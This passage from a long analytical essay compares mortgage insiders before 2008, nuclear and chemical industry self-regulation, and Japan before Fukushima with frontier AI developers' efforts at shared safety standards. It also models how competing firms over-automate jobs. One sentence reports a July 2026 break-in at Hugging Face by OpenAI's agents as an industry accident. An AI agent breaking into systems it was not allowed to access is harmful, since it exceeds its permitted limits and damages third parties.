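*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined what those people believed by using public records to trace the homes they bought and sold. The sample was 400 mid-level managers who worked on securitised mortgages, drawn from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. For comparison, the study also traced the home purchases and sales of 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property and 400 analysts who covered companies outside housing. All three groups earned good incomes, but only the managers had inside knowledge of the mortgage market.

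A manager who knew that a crash was coming could have sold his house and rented, or at least put off buying a bigger one. The average manager did neither, and during the boom the managers increased their exposure to housing by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. Kling, in *Knowledge vs. Incentives*, quotes the finding that they did this more in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York, and that their home investments performed significantly worse overall. In a 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues reported that real estate lawyers, another group of sophisticated outsiders, had done better with their homes than the managers.

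The evidence has limits. Managers may have bought homes because they needed them, for example after having a baby, even if they expected prices to fall. But people in the comparison groups had babies too, and buying a second home is easier to postpone. A manager might also have known that particular loans in his bundles were bad and still have expected house prices in general to rise. And these managers did not run the banks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Wall Street as a whole saw the crash coming and sold the risk to buyers who did not.

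The managers' second homes also bear on the argument of the commenter in the first section, who said that AI leaders would hardly build something they expected to kill them and their families. That inference is fair up to a point, since the homes are good evidence that the managers sincerely felt safe. But the managers were wrong, so sharing a risk doesn't show that someone has judged it accurately.

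An observer can learn about a danger from insiders' behaviour only if real danger would change that behaviour. The housing danger was real, and the insiders bought anyway. Engineers who fly in their own aircraft provide much better evidence, because their profession has learned from a century of crashes and they can test the parts. Hardly anyone working in mortgages in 2006 had seen house prices fall across America, and their models had little data on such a fall. AI leaders who say that they might die too differ from both groups because they do not claim to feel safe.

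### The banks that held back

Not every bank behaved like Citigroup. Most of America's thousands of smaller banks had little to do with mortgage CDOs. JPMorgan kept few of the top-rated slices because its managers thought the thin returns did not justify the risk. Goldman Sachs began to cut its exposure in December 2006, after its mortgage desk lost money ten days in a row. PIMCO, a large bond investor, stopped managing new CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. All of them faced the same temptations, so competition and bonuses did not make recklessness inevitable.

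The size of executives' stakes does not seem to have distinguished the banks that did well from those that did badly. In March 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of bank supervisors from five countries, compared large firms that had come through the first months of the crisis well with those that had not. The better ones had worked out for themselves what their securities were worth instead of relying on credit ratings. They also passed bad news quickly between departments and up to senior managers, and charged their traders for the funding and balance sheet that a trade used, so they were more likely to find out that they were in danger.

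In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), Prince recalled that almost his first act as chief executive in 2003 was to make Citigroup's risk department independent of the businesses it checked. The department's head reported directly to him, and the department's pay did not depend on those businesses' profits. This was good practice and somewhat ahead of its time, but it did little about the mortgage securities, because an independent risk officer who trusts a top credit rating will approve the same purchase as a trader who trusts it.

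Some of the restraint also protected the bank more than it protected society. Goldman reduced its own danger partly by selling mortgage securities to others and betting against them, so others in the financial system took the losses. When that system seized up in September 2008, Goldman's lenders grew nervous. It had to place itself under the Federal Reserve's supervision to get dependable access to emergency loans, and it took $10 billion from the government the following month. A bank can avoid some of the losses in a crash by passing its risk to somebody else, but no company could do that with a risk of human extinction.

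### Expecting a rescue

Governments rescued the banks because letting them all fail would have been worse. The American programme alone had $700 billion to spend. Greenspan told the hearing that banks needed support that only the state could provide, by replacing private credit with its own.

Anyone who expects such a rescue expects to lose less if the bank fails. The bank's lenders benefit most. Lenders normally charge a reckless bank more interest or refuse to lend to it, and Greenspan had counted on this mutual monitoring to keep markets stable. A lender who thinks the state will repay him has little reason to monitor the bank.

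John Snow, a former Treasury Secretary, described how this worked at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the government had created but did not formally guarantee. Investors treated their debt almost like the government's own, so the companies could borrow at close to the government's rate, buy almost anything that paid more and keep the difference. Members of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the bailout, heard that Citigroup had the same kind of implicit guarantee and that its business would have cost more to run without it.

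The guarantee also rewards banks for failing together. A government can close one bank and let its rivals take over the customers, but it can't close all of them. Economists call this the "too many to fail" problem. Suppose a bank can make unusual loans, which have a 5 per cent chance of ruining it alone and losing its owners $10 billion. It can instead make the same loans as everyone else, which have an 8 per cent chance of ruining the whole industry, but a rescue would then limit its owners' loss to $4 billion. The owners' expected loss is $500 million on the unusual loans and $320 million on the common ones, so the bank makes the common ones, even though they are more likely to ruin it and would ruin the other banks too.

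It is hard to say how much of the recklessness before 2008 came from expecting a rescue. Lenders had precedents, unlike the East India Company's officials in 1770. In 1984, after the government rescued Continental Illinois, a senior official told Congress that it would not let any of the 11 largest banks fail. But rescue was never certain, as Lehman's lenders discovered, and it did not spare Citigroup's shareholders, whose shares fell to a few dollars each. Prince lost his job before Citigroup was rescued. A manager who thinks his securities are free of risk also doesn't need to expect a bailout to buy them. The expectation of rescue probably lowered banks' borrowing costs more than it encouraged bankers to take risks.

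A bailout requires a state that survives the disaster. In 2008 governments could still tax and borrow, and people still accepted their money. A frontier AI developer might hope for similar help in an economic breakdown that the government survived. After human extinction nobody would be left to send or receive the money, and after a permanent loss of control to AI nobody could count on a government being able to act. Leaders of AI companies therefore can't discount these two outcomes by expecting a bailout, but they can still sincerely underestimate them, as the managers who bought second homes underestimated the crash.

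## Nuclear plant operators after Three Mile Island

America's nuclear operators, unlike the mortgage bankers of 2006, had a disaster to learn from and still had their businesses afterwards. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its two reactors. The staff misread their instruments, decided that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The building around the reactor held, little radiation escaped, and nobody has shown that the accident killed anyone.

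A similar valve had stuck eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Its operators made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and they corrected it in time. No one warned the operators at Three Mile Island about the mistake.

After the 1979 accident, the companies that ran reactors concluded that the public would not forgive a second one, whoever caused it. An accident at the worst-run plant in the country could therefore close all the others. In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over a hundred interviews, Rees (1994) found that safety practices were appalling before the accident and improved dramatically after it. He gave much of the credit to a body that the companies set up to police themselves.

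The operators feared losing their industry, a far smaller loss than economic and social breakdown or human extinction. But their response is the best historical case for the mutual vulnerability argument, because a shared danger led them to restrain one another.

### One careful operator among fifty

Suppose fifty companies each own reactors worth $2 billion. Each company has a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious accident over the next ten years, and a single accident anywhere closes all the reactors. The chance of at least one accident is about 22.2 per cent. If one company makes its own plants perfectly safe, the chance falls to 21.8 per cent, which reduces that company's expected loss by about $8 million. If all fifty companies halve their risk, the chance falls to 11.8 per cent, which reduces each company's expected loss by about $208 million.

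So the danger gave an operator some reason to spend money on its own plants, and a much stronger reason to join a pact under which everyone's were inspected. In the rule from the first section, D is small for a company acting alone and large for the fifty acting together. But each company would still prefer the other forty-nine to do the work, so the pact needs a way to identify members that shirk and make them stop.

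American utilities gave up little by helping one another. Each sold electricity in its own territory, at prices a state commission approved, so a utility in Georgia lost no customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania to run a reactor better.

### How the institute worked

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its recommendations had four themes, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*: closer involvement by managers, shared standards of conduct, learning from experience, and professionalism. Within weeks of the commission's report, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta.

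The institute relied mainly on inspection. Teams of its employees and experienced people on loan from other utilities visited each plant and watched the staff at work. The borrowed inspectors did similar jobs at their own utilities, so they were hard to fool, and they could take good ideas back with them. The team then presented its findings in person to the company's chief executive. A plant that did badly got its next inspection sooner, with extra visits in between to check on progress.

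The institute graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public, which made it easier for staff to speak freely to inspectors. But it showed the grades, with company names, to the industry's chief executives at a closed meeting, so an executive whose plant had scored 5 had to sit among peers whose businesses that plant endangered.

The industry's insurer also saw the institute's evaluation reports. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual, so the utilities it insures own it and pay for one another's losses. In 1984 it made access to the reports a condition of insuring the Philadelphia Electric Company. An insurer that has the reports can charge a badly run plant more or refuse to cover it.

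The institute couldn't fine an operator or shut down its reactors, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could do both, and the institute could show it a stubborn company's record. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute seldom shared its assessments with the NRC. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, counted two occasions on which it had chosen to do so.

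### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran Peach Bottom, a plant with two working reactors downriver from Three Mile Island. The institute's dealings with the company became public because the company's president, John Austin, sent the NRC a confidential letter that Zack Pate, the institute's president, had written to the company's board (Austin 1988). The letter set out three years of warnings.

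In December 1984 the institute's inspectors found performance declining at Peach Bottom and told the company's two top executives. A year later the inspectors gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and the company's managers were so defensive at the next meeting that the institute sent a special letter about it. In April 1986 Pate met the two executives privately in Philadelphia. Operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, and the company had not trained them on similar errors at other plants.

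The NRC was complaining as well. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors. The institute's inspectors returned in October, found some improvement and raised the grade to 4. In November the NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive in private.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to sit with the shifts and make the operators more professional. The engineers found operators asleep and told the company's managers. When that achieved nothing, they told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. Witnesses in the company's own investigation described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

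The company's executives blamed the plant. In August 1987 Pate told a board committee that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but that any improvement was unlikely to last because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. In September the inspectors rated Peach Bottom 5 again. The chief executive asked them, in effect, why they were bringing him all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to let the institute see the interviews from its investigation, and gave way only after a long phone call from Pate.

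Pate sent his letter of 11 January 1988 to the board's committee, bypassing the executives. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but held headquarters responsible for it. He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, while apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He also asked the company to give copies to its insurer, to the other utilities that owned part of Peach Bottom and to the NRC's chairman.

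Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. In March the company announced a new president, a new head of its nuclear business and the chief executive's retirement, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC's fine for the sleeping was $1.25 million, the largest it had ever imposed, according to the same newspaper's *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

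The institute knew for more than two years that Peach Bottom was badly run, yet it raised the plant's grade a few months before the shutdown. Whistleblowers exposed the operators' sleeping on duty, and a regulator stopped the reactors. The institute's contribution was to pursue the executives, who were content to blame the operators. Even then, the directors had a financial reason to listen, because the two idle reactors were costing the company money.

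### The safety record

By the industry's own count, unplanned automatic shutdowns at the typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to about one a year in the early 1990s. An unplanned shutdown means something has gone wrong, and it puts stress on the equipment, so the fall is a fair sign of better operation. Reactors' output also rose from less than 60 per cent of the maximum in 1980 to close to 90 per cent twenty years later. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979.

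It is hard to say how much of this the institute caused. The NRC tightened its rules just as the institute began its inspections, and operators were gaining experience with plants that were often only a few years old. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements against new plants, whose members learned enough engineering and law to identify each plant's faults. An idle reactor also earns nothing, so an operator had good reason to prevent shutdowns even if it did not care about the rest of the industry. The institute's grades were confidential, so outsiders could not easily check them against what happened at the plants.

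The two sets of inspectors did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water.

The institute probably spread good practice faster than a regulator could have alone, and it embarrassed executives whom fines hardly affected. But Peach Bottom suggests that the institute depended heavily on the NRC. The chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker enforcement.

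### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of several trade associations, observes that such codes appear in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

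The codes set no numerical targets for cutting pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others in the same industry, adjusting for size. The sample included 130 members of the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these companies owned about a third of the plants.

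Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and did not clean up any faster. In some of the comparisons they cleaned up more slowly, but the difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that membership brought no benefit than that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and after 1990 it was the non-members that sped up their cuts.

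King and Lenox's explanation is that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want to hide a poor record. A heavy polluter could join, look like the other members and face less outside pressure. The Duke Chronicle's article on the research, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), noted that joining was also cheap.

They also describe what the companies shared as a "reputational" commons. Fishermen who overfish a shared sea run out of fish, whatever the public thinks of them. A chemical company, by contrast, suffers from its industry's pollution mainly through bad publicity, which a trade association can fight without reducing the pollution.

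The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. It also measured routine pollution rather than accidents like Bhopal, which the programme might have made less likely.

### Japan before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Tokyo Electric Power Company's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's other reactors then closed one by one, mostly for routine inspections, and could not get permission to restart. By May 2012 none of the country's roughly fifty remaining reactors was running. Like American operators after Three Mile Island, Japan's operators all bore the consequences of an accident at one company's plant.

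This had not made them careful beforehand. In 2002 Tokyo Electric admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years. In 2008 its own calculations showed that a tsunami at Fukushima could rise above 15 metres, more than twice the height the plant could withstand, but the company put off acting on them. The industry had had its own institute to inspect members' plants since 2005, but it lacked the American institute's authority over chief executives. It also had no strong regulator to back it up, because the safety regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

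Japan's operators had also never had a meltdown at home, and they could regard Three Mile Island as an American failure. European regulators took it more seriously and began to require filters that remove radioactivity from gas vented out of a damaged reactor building. Japanese and American regulators did not require them, as Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation* recounts. At Fukushima, the unfiltered gas contaminated so much land that about 100,000 people had to move away long term. American operators shared a fear of another accident, but their industry had still judged the filters too expensive.

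### What the AI industry has

Shared danger restrained American nuclear operators partly because the industry had survived a recent accident, it had few members, inspections could reveal an operator that lagged behind, and there were penalties.

| | US nuclear power after 1979 | US chemicals after Bhopal | Japanese nuclear power before 2011 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent accident the industry survived | Yes | Yes, but abroad | No meltdown at home | Smaller incidents |
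| Few members | Roughly 50 companies | About 180 | About ten | A handful, with some rivals outside |
| Inspections that reveal a laggard | Yes | Self-assessment | Weak | Planned |
| Penalties behind them | Yes | Expulsion, never used | Weak | None from an industry body |

The AI industry has few members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes safety guidance and helps members share information about threats. It is closer to Responsible Care than to the nuclear institute, because it doesn't inspect its members' laboratories or grade them.

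Three of its founders want something stronger. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

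The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up an AI Safety Organisation* (Li, 2026, in Chinese) reports that the planners hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself. They expected Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, to fall outside the first round of evaluations, so that round wouldn't restrain those companies.

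The authority is modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies had wanted federal involvement too. Li writes that the White House drafted an order for a joint public and private body, but that the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it, and that officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

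Unlike American nuclear utilities, AI companies also compete for the same customers, so a standard that slows one down helps another. Competition law makes cooperation harder still. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He feared that the leading companies would use their rules to keep rivals out, a reasonable worry about any industry that writes its own rules.

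In November 2026 seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also endorsed a declaration in Paris that supports independent evaluations, but the French announcement specified no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). In December executives from the main developers attended a reception where King Charles launched a set of principles for AI. The principles were not meant to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

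Legislators have gone further than the companies. Illinois passed a bill in 2026 that requires audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Under a draft federal bill, licensed auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, but the developer would not have to follow their advice. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described the bill's passage as doubtful.

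The AI industry has had accidents, such as the break-in at the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but none has done damage on the scale of a meltdown. It is also unclear whether one developer's accident would shut down the others. Nuclear operators believed that an accident at one plant would close the rest, because the public was hostile and a regulator had the power to shut them down. AI companies have less reason to expect this from a rival's accident, because they face a president who, as Fladgate reports, has dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". A severe enough accident could change that, but not if it caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to set up an institute like the nuclear industry's.

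## Companies that automate away their own customers

America's nuclear operators feared a sudden accident at one plant, but an economic collapse could build up slowly from ordinary business decisions. When a company replaces some of its staff with AI, it saves their wages, but the people it dismisses have less to spend, so other companies sell less. If enough companies did this, they could all run short of customers.

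*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which companies know exactly how much spending their layoffs destroy, unlike the bankers who thought their bonds were safe. The companies still automate well past the point that would be best for their own profits, because each bears only a small share of the loss it causes.

### Seven firms with a hundred jobs each

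In the paper's illustration, put here in dollars, seven identical firms each employ 100 people at $100 a day. AI can do any of these jobs for $30 a day, so a firm saves $70 a day on each job it automates. But fitting the AI into its business also costs money, from almost nothing for the easiest job, rising steadily to $100 a day for the hardest.

A worker who loses a job paying $100 a day recovers $30 a day from new work or benefits, so his income falls by $70. Workers spend half their income on what these seven firms sell, so each lost job reduces the firms' combined sales by $35 a day. Because the firms share the market equally, the one that cut the job loses only $5 of that, and its six rivals lose the other $30.

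Automating a job saves a firm $70 and loses it $5 in sales, so the firm profits from automating any job that costs less than $65 to convert, and it automates 65 jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 of lost sales and automate only 35 jobs each.

In general, let s be the saving on each job, N the number of firms and k the conversion cost of the hardest job. Let l be the spending that each lost job takes out of the sector:

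l = share of income that workers spend in the sector × share of lost wages not replaced × wage

Each firm automates a share (s − l/N)/k of its jobs, but the firms' joint profit would be highest if each automated (s − l)/k. In the example, each firm automates (70 − 5)/100, or 65 per cent, of its jobs, while the share that would maximise joint profit is (70 − 35)/100, or 35 per cent.

According to the paper's profit equation, if every firm automates 35 jobs, each earns about $610 a day more than if nobody had automated. If every firm automates 65, each earns only about $160 more. (The paper sets the wage at 1, which makes the gains 0.061 and 0.016 for each job the firm started with.) When there are very many firms, each one ignores the lost spending and automates 70 jobs. The gain then disappears, because half the saving on wages is spent on conversion and lost sales cancel the other half.

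A single owner of all seven firms would stop at 35 jobs, because he would bear the whole loss of sales. In the rule from the first section, V is the decision-maker's own loss, and competition cuts it to a seventh of the firms' combined loss.

### Why foresight and promises fail

Suppose one firm stops at 35 jobs while its six rivals automate 65. Their layoffs still reduce its sales, and it saves less on wages than they do. It ends up about $290 a day worse off than if nobody had automated, whereas it would have been $160 better off if it had joined in.

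Suppose all seven firms promise to stop at 35 jobs, and one of them secretly automates 65. That firm gains about $1,060 a day instead of $610. Whether or not its rivals keep the promise, a firm earns $450 a day more by automating 65 jobs than by stopping at 35. Trust between the firms therefore doesn't solve the problem, as it would in a stag hunt, where hunters who trust each other keep to the plan.

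A pact among six of the seven firms would have trouble too. By the paper's formula, the six would each automate 40 jobs and gain about $475 a day. The seventh would rather stay out, because it would gain about $910 a day by continuing to automate 65 jobs, compared with $610 if it joined.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that a firm can't easily see how much of a rival's work AI does, and that automation is expensive to reverse. By the time other firms discover that one has cheated, retaliation may not undo the damage. Both problems were smaller for American nuclear utilities, because they let one another's engineers into their control rooms and did not compete for customers.

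With other numbers, automation leaves all the firms worse off. Suppose the AI costs $50 a day, conversion costs nothing, and workers spend their whole income on the seven firms' goods. Each automated job then saves its firm $50 a day but cuts spending on the seven firms' goods by $70, of which that firm loses only $10. Because it saves more than it loses, every firm automates all its jobs, and each ends up $20 a day poorer per job than if none had automated.

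If conversion costs nothing, this happens only when a dismissed worker's lost spending exceeds the saving from replacing him. With conversion costs, the firms can lose money even when the saving is larger, because they pay to convert jobs they would have done better not to convert.

Firms can still lose money by automating when AI is cheaper. If AI were free, conversion cost as much as in the first example, and workers spent their whole income on the firms' goods, the firms would automate 90 jobs each and be about $1,350 a day worse off than if nobody had automated. If workers spent half their income there, as before, the firms would automate 95 jobs each and be about $1,660 a day better off. In that case, even a cartel whose members all kept to their agreement would automate 65 jobs at each firm, because it protects its members' profits and cares about workers only for what they spend.

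### A tax or a basic income

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that the job's loss costs other firms. In the example, the tax is $30 a day, which has the same effect as doubling the price of AI. A firm would then save $40 for each job it automated but lose $5 of its own sales, so it would stop at 35 jobs without needing to trust anyone.

The firms might still oppose the tax. If each automated 35 jobs, it would pay $1,050 a day in tax and end up about $440 a day worse off than if nobody had automated. Each firm would get the full gain of $610 only if the government returned the money to all of them equally. The paper makes a stronger case for spending it on the people who lost their jobs, through wage insurance or retraining. That would also reduce the spending lost to automation, so the tax could fall over time.

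In the model, a universal basic income doesn't change how many jobs a firm automates. Everybody receives the same amount, employed or not, so every firm's sales rise by a fixed sum. Automating the next job still saves the firm $70 and costs it $5 of sales. A tax on profits doesn't change the number of jobs automated either, because the choice that earned the most before the tax still earns the most after it.

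Giving workers shares in their firms would reduce automation slightly. Even if the seven firms gave workers all their profits, they would automate about 61 jobs instead of 65. No firm would do this voluntarily, because only about seven cents of every dollar it gave its workers would come back to it as sales.

The paper judges these policies by whether they bring automation down to the level that is best for the firms. A basic income looks better when judged as protection against a collapse, since people who have lost their wages could still buy things. To apply the automation tax, a tax authority could look at a company's payroll and AI spending, as the paper suggests, but it would struggle with a new company that had never hired people to do the work. If only one country taxed automation, the tax might also drive it abroad.

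### Where the lost wages go

The damage in the model depends on how much spending disappears along with the wages, and some of its assumptions make that amount large.

One assumption is that dismissed workers recover only 30 per cent of their pay. If they soon found jobs at 80 per cent of their old wage, the seven firms would automate about 69 jobs where 60 would be best, a much smaller gap than at 30 per cent. If the new jobs paid better than the old ones, the firms would automate too little, because most of the workers' extra spending would go to each firm's rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that technology has often led to better jobs eventually, but cite research in which displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

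Few industries sell half of what their own employees buy. Someone who loses a job at a software company mostly cuts back on holidays, meals and clothes, so even a software monopolist would bear little of the loss. Only the owner of a large part of the whole economy would hold back like the monopolist in the example. The paper therefore argues that a single-sector model understates the problem.

The assumption about owners has the opposite effect. In the basic model, they spend none of their profits on the firms' goods. In an extension they spend some, and if they spent half, the firms would automate about 61 jobs, still far more than 35. But in the model, nobody receives the $30 a day that a firm pays for AI or the money it pays to convert the jobs. If owners, AI suppliers and installers all spent half their income on the seven firms' goods, as the workers do, automation would not reduce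 the firms' sales, because the money would only change hands. The trap therefore requires the people who gain from automation to spend a smaller share of their income than the people who lose. They probably do, since the rich save more, but they certainly spend something.

The firms in the basic model also never cut production. When spending falls, they sell the same goods at lower prices, which benefits anyone whose income has held up. So the model describes falling prices, wages and profits, but not the factory closures that happen in a depression.

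Falling wages, new competitors and more productive AI don't solve the problem. Falling wages make automation less attractive, but they also reduce what workers can spend. If wages fell almost to the price of AI, firms would stop replacing people, but workers would be nearly as poor as if they had lost their jobs. New firms generally widen the gap, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the loss. More productive AI widens it too. Each firm automates further in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, but when they all do it, no firm's market share grows.

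The paper also leaves out time. Its firms all choose once, at the same moment. Real companies would automate over years, during which workers could retrain and governments could respond. However, a company that has dismantled a department cannot quickly rebuild it.

### The company that sells the AI

Most of this concerns companies that buy AI, but frontier developers sell it, so the table adds what such a supplier would earn in the example. All amounts are per firm per day, and workers' income includes what dismissed workers recover. Before automation, each firm's workers earned a total of $10,000 a day.

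| Firms in the market | Jobs automated out of 100 | Rise in the firm's profit | Workers' income | AI supplier's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35 | $610 | $7,550 | $1,050 |
| Two | 52.5 | $460 | $6,330 | $1,580 |
| Seven | 65 | $160 | $5,450 | $1,950 |
| Very many | 70 | Nothing | $5,100 | $2,100 |

The supplier sells the most AI when its customers gain nothing from buying it. They keep buying because any one of them would be worse off if it alone stopped. The supplier therefore has no incentive to help them agree to buy less, and good reason to oppose the automation tax, which would cut its sales to each of the seven firms from $1,950 to $1,050.

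This assumes a fixed price of $30 for AI, but a supplier without competitors could charge more. If running the AI cost it nothing, it would earn the most from the seven firms by charging $47.50, and each firm would then automate 47.5 jobs. So a supplier's market power might slow automation, though the supplier would be raising the price to increase its own profit, not to keep its customers' customers in work.

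A severe slump would hurt a real developer too. Some of its business customers would go bankrupt, households would cancel their subscriptions, and investors might stop paying for its next data centre. Unless the economy could run without mass consumers (see the next section), the developer would eventually suffer with everyone else. But the shops and restaurants that the laid-off workers used would lose business first, and in the meantime each round of layoffs would bring the developer more sales.

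### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 an essay about this kind of collapse may have helped push down American share prices, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published the essay, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, with Alap Shah. It is written as a memo dated June 2028.

The first layoffs, in early 2026, raise profits and share prices. Companies put the savings into more AI, which lets them dismiss more people. National output grows strongly, but much of it is what the essay calls "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary consumers. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* quotes the essay's description of the owners of computing power, who "saw their wealth explode as labor costs vanished".

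In this scenario, unemployment is 10.2 per cent by June 2028, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 per cent from its peak in October 2026. Well-paid people who lost their jobs can't keep up their mortgage payments, which threatens the $13 trillion mortgage market. Software companies default on their loans because their clients' AI agents can write the software instead.

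Debt is the most important thing the essay adds to the model. A worker who cuts his spending by $35 a day hurts shops a little, but if he stops paying his mortgage he can hurt his lender much more, and such losses spread, as they did in 2008. The borrowers in the scenario are also people lenders considered safe.

Citrini warned in its second sentence that it was presenting "a scenario, not a prediction" (Claims Journal, 2026). A senior White House economist still called it "science fiction".

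*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the longest reply, which came from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Citadel argues that new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. It also argues that replacing office workers on the essay's scale would take vastly more computing power than companies now use, and that the extra demand would raise its price. Companies would keep workers wherever AI cost more. In the seven-firm example, raising the price of AI from $30 to $80 would reduce automation from 65 jobs to 15.

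Frank Flight, who wrote the reply, returned to this point in *The Economics of Intelligence* (April 2026). He argued that the computing needed rises with the square of a task's complexity, so a task twice as complex needs four times as much. This may well slow automation for some years, but it is a weaker reason to expect automation to stop, because high computing prices encourage companies to build more capacity.

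In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Citadel Securities also disputes that the money vanishes. It argues that productivity gains lower prices, so wages buy more, and that companies reinvest their profits or pay them out. It concedes that owners of capital spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but says they still spend some of it.

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, made the same objection using the essay's own numbers. GDP can't rise while every kind of spending falls. If the workers' share of national income falls from 56 to 46 per cent, those ten percentage points go to owners of capital, who consume some of the money and save the rest. Their savings pay for investment, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies are spending on data centres.

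This rules out ghost GDP, at least as the essay describes it, but not an ordinary recession, in which GDP falls as well. Savings fund investment only if somebody wants to invest, and companies seldom want to expand when their customers are disappearing. Brad DeLong, another economist, wrote in response to Josh Barro that nothing in the memo explains why productivity gains that raise most people's real incomes would make consumption collapse. He is right, but his objection applies only if AI raises most people's incomes, which is the point in dispute.

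The Kent Clark Center asked finance experts a narrower question, whether an AI productivity boom over the next five years would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many white-collar staff. Weighted by confidence, 61 per cent were uncertain, 10 per cent agreed and 29 per cent disagreed. Anil Kashyap, one of the experts, objected that the Citrini scenario requires large organisations to change far faster than is plausible. Speed matters because the same number of layoffs does much less harm over twenty years than over two.

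### Jobs and spending so far

Employment figures from early 2026 did not look like the start of the Citrini scenario. Citadel Securities pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed had risen 11 per cent in a year, although the essay described software jobs as already collapsing. A survey of American workers found that daily use of generative AI at work was holding steady. However, advertisements do not always lead to hires, and neither figure is much help in predicting what will happen once AI agents become more capable.

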